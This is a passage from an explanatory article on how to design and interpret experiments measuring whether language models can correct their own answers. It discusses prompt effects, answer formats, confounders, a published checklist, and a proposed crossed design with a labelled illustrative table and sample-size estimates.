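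The experiments are also incompletely documented. OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these models cannot be used to test the effect of size. Huang and colleagues identified their version of GPT-4 only by the date they used it. Two snapshots of GPT-3.5 had similar accuracy but reviewed their answers very differently, so a model's name is not enough to identify what the researchers tested.

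Later training is probably the most serious confounder. Kumar and colleagues used it to reduce one Gemini model's harm rate on mathematics from 30% to about 2% without changing the model's size. If a company gives its stronger models more of this training, capability and self-correction will rise together even if neither causes the other. A developer can still use a comparison across companies to learn which of the tested models loses less accuracy under a particular prompt, but not whether a more capable version of the same model would lose less.

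### One prompt, different treatments

Giving every model the same review prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the prompt can affect each model differently. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost after one review, and how much more Llama-2 lost.

| Review prompt | GSM8K: GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-2 | Gap | CommonsenseQA: GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-2 | Gap |
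|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the answer could be correct or incorrect, and report serious problems | 3.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
| Determine whether the answer is correct and, if it is wrong, find the problems | 1.5 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 38.0 | 28.5 |
| Verify whether the answer is correct and explain | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 40.0 | 37.5 |

The "verify" prompt gave the smallest gap between the models on GSM8K and the largest on CommonsenseQA. GPT-4-Turbo did better every time, so we can be fairly confident about which model does better here, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the prompt. If two models were closer in capability, the choice of prompt could easily change which one scored higher.

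Models also differ in how closely they follow the same instruction. GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict before its reasons, and when Liu and colleagues wrote a prompt to make it reason first, it did so in only some of its responses. The prompt still produced a net gain of seven correct answers on CommonsenseQA, compared with one when the verdict came first. When its initial answers contained no reasoning, GPT-3.5 lost seven correct answers if the review began with the verdict and gained seven if it began with reasons. A model that ignores part of a prompt has been tested under different conditions from one that follows it.

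No single wording can solve this. Researchers can use several prompts and check whether the ranking of the models holds across them.

### Questions with and without answer options

In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) tested six models on questions posed both with and without answer options. One question asks which church all Mexicans belong to, and the right answer is that there is no such church. Without options, Llama-3.1-8B first answered "The Roman Catholic Church", qualified this over two reviews and changed it to "None" in the third. With options, it chose a wrong answer, switched to another wrong one and reached the right one only in the fifth review.

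The next table shows the number of right answers on TinyTruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, before and after one review. The researchers used their basic prompt, and the reported scores correspond to 95 questions.

| Model | Without options | Change | With options | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 49 → 47 | −2 | 13 → 16 | +3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77 → 68 | −9 | 58 → 64 | +6 |
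| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 → 65 | −1 | 50 → 55 | +5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 69 → 70 | +1 | 50 → 52 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80 → 81 | +1 | 74 → 73 | −1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77 → 77 | 0 | 83 → 79 | −4 |

With options, the four weakest models gained and the two strongest lost. Without options, there was no such pattern, and Qwen2.5-3B went from the largest gain to the largest loss. The options also affected the measure of capability, since Gemini started 25 answers ahead of Qwen2.5-3B with them but level without them.

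Rahmani and colleagues conclude that models change open answers more readily, often for the better in the first round or two, while with multiple choice they are more likely to keep right answers but have trouble correcting wrong ones. The first-round totals only partly support this. On TinyTruthfulQA, the six models together lost 10 right answers without options and gained 11 with them. On DisambiguationQA, where the task is to identify whom a pronoun refers to, they gained 7 without options and lost 9 with them, out of 720 answers in each form. These changes are small, and their direction depended on the benchmark.

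Scoring also differed between the two forms. A program compared the chosen option with the right one, while language models judged the open answers. A judge might accept a vague revision that would not have matched any option, so part of the difference in results may come from the scoring. SmolLM2 got 13 answers right with options, fewer than the 19 expected from guessing among five, which suggests that the program could not parse some of the model's answers.

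The format of the final answer also affected how models ranked in Huang and Zhang's experiment. They asked for a free reply, a yes or no, or a choice between two lettered options. When users stated the opposite opinion, the rankings were similar across the three formats, with average correlations between formats of 0.78 to 0.93. When users only disputed the answer, the averages were 0.30 to 0.63. A ranking of models by how often they change their answers when users only dispute them may therefore apply only to the format in which researchers measured it.

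### A checklist for self-correction experiments

The survey by Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, includes a checklist for such experiments. It asks researchers to begin by stating their question, because different questions need different evidence. To test whether a model can improve its own answers unaided, they must

- not use the known correct answers during the review
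- have the same model answer and review, with the same information
- write a prompt for the initial answer that is as good as they can make it.

The last requirement rules out gains that come from fixing a handicap the researchers created. Kamoi and colleagues found that one well-known method included wrongly labeled examples in some of its initial prompts but gave appropriate instructions for the review. They also recommend measuring how well a model detects errors, not just its final accuracy.

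To test whether self-correction is better than other methods, the checklist also requires a comparison with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation. For a review that takes three calls, a fair comparison is a vote among three independent answers. The same number of calls takes more computation with a larger model. A 70-billion-parameter model does roughly ten times as much computation per word as a 7-billion-parameter one, so a three-call review by the larger model uses about as much computation as a vote among 30 answers from the smaller one.

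Kamoi and colleagues wrote the checklist to test whether a correction method works, so an experiment could meet every requirement and still compare models that differ in many ways besides capability.

### A design that could answer the question

A better experiment would use one open-weight family in four or more sizes, with training as similar as possible. Each model would answer every question several times, and every model would then review all of these answers under several prompts. The prompts would present each answer as the reviewer's own, because models correct more errors when a prompt attributes the errors to someone else.

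Two studies have already used parts of this design. Silver and colleagues gave all the models the same faulty openings to continue. Tao and colleagues had models revise one another's answers, and found that only the strongest, DeepSeek-R1, generally improved other models' answers on the mathematical test.

The invented recovery rates below show what a crossed design can reveal.

| Reviewer | Small model's errors | Large model's errors |
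|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30% | 12% |
| Large model | 45% | 25% |

When each model reviews only its own answers, the large model looks worse than the small one, at 25% compared with 30%. When both review the same errors, the large model does better, by 15 points on the small model's errors and by 13 on its own. An ordinary experiment hides this advantage because of the selection effect, by which a strong model's remaining errors come from harder questions. The large model's lead is nearly as big on its own errors as on the small model's, so it has little special difficulty with its own mistakes. Only the table cells in which a model reviews itself measure intrinsic self-correction.

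A reviewer shows judgement only if it scores higher than it would by ignoring the existing answers and solving the problems again, so each cell in the comparison needs its own baseline. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% on Tao and colleagues' mathematical test and GPT-4o scored 80.1%, so R1 could raise GPT-4o's score by almost 15 points without reading its answers.

The researchers should report format failures separately, since a rise like Llama-3.1-8B's from 17.4% to 43.0% in Zhang's comparison may have little to do with finding errors. They should also run the whole analysis on two sets of answers from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does in its null test. Any difference between the two sets beyond chance must come from the method.

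The questions must be hard enough for the largest model to make mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recovery rates of 30% and 40%, researchers need about 350 independent errors from each model. A model with 95% accuracy would have to answer about 7,000 questions to produce that many errors, while a model with 65% accuracy would need only 1,000.

With four models, 1,000 questions and five answers to each, there would be 20,000 initial answers. Four reviewers using three prompts would produce 240,000 reviews of these answers. Each review takes two calls, so the total would be 500,000 calls including the initial answers. That is a lot, but Nikeghbal and colleagues made more than 500,000 calls for their study of MMLU alone. The result would apply to only one model family. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models of similar size have behaved very differently, so at least two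 more families would have to show the same pattern before it could be attributed to capability in general.
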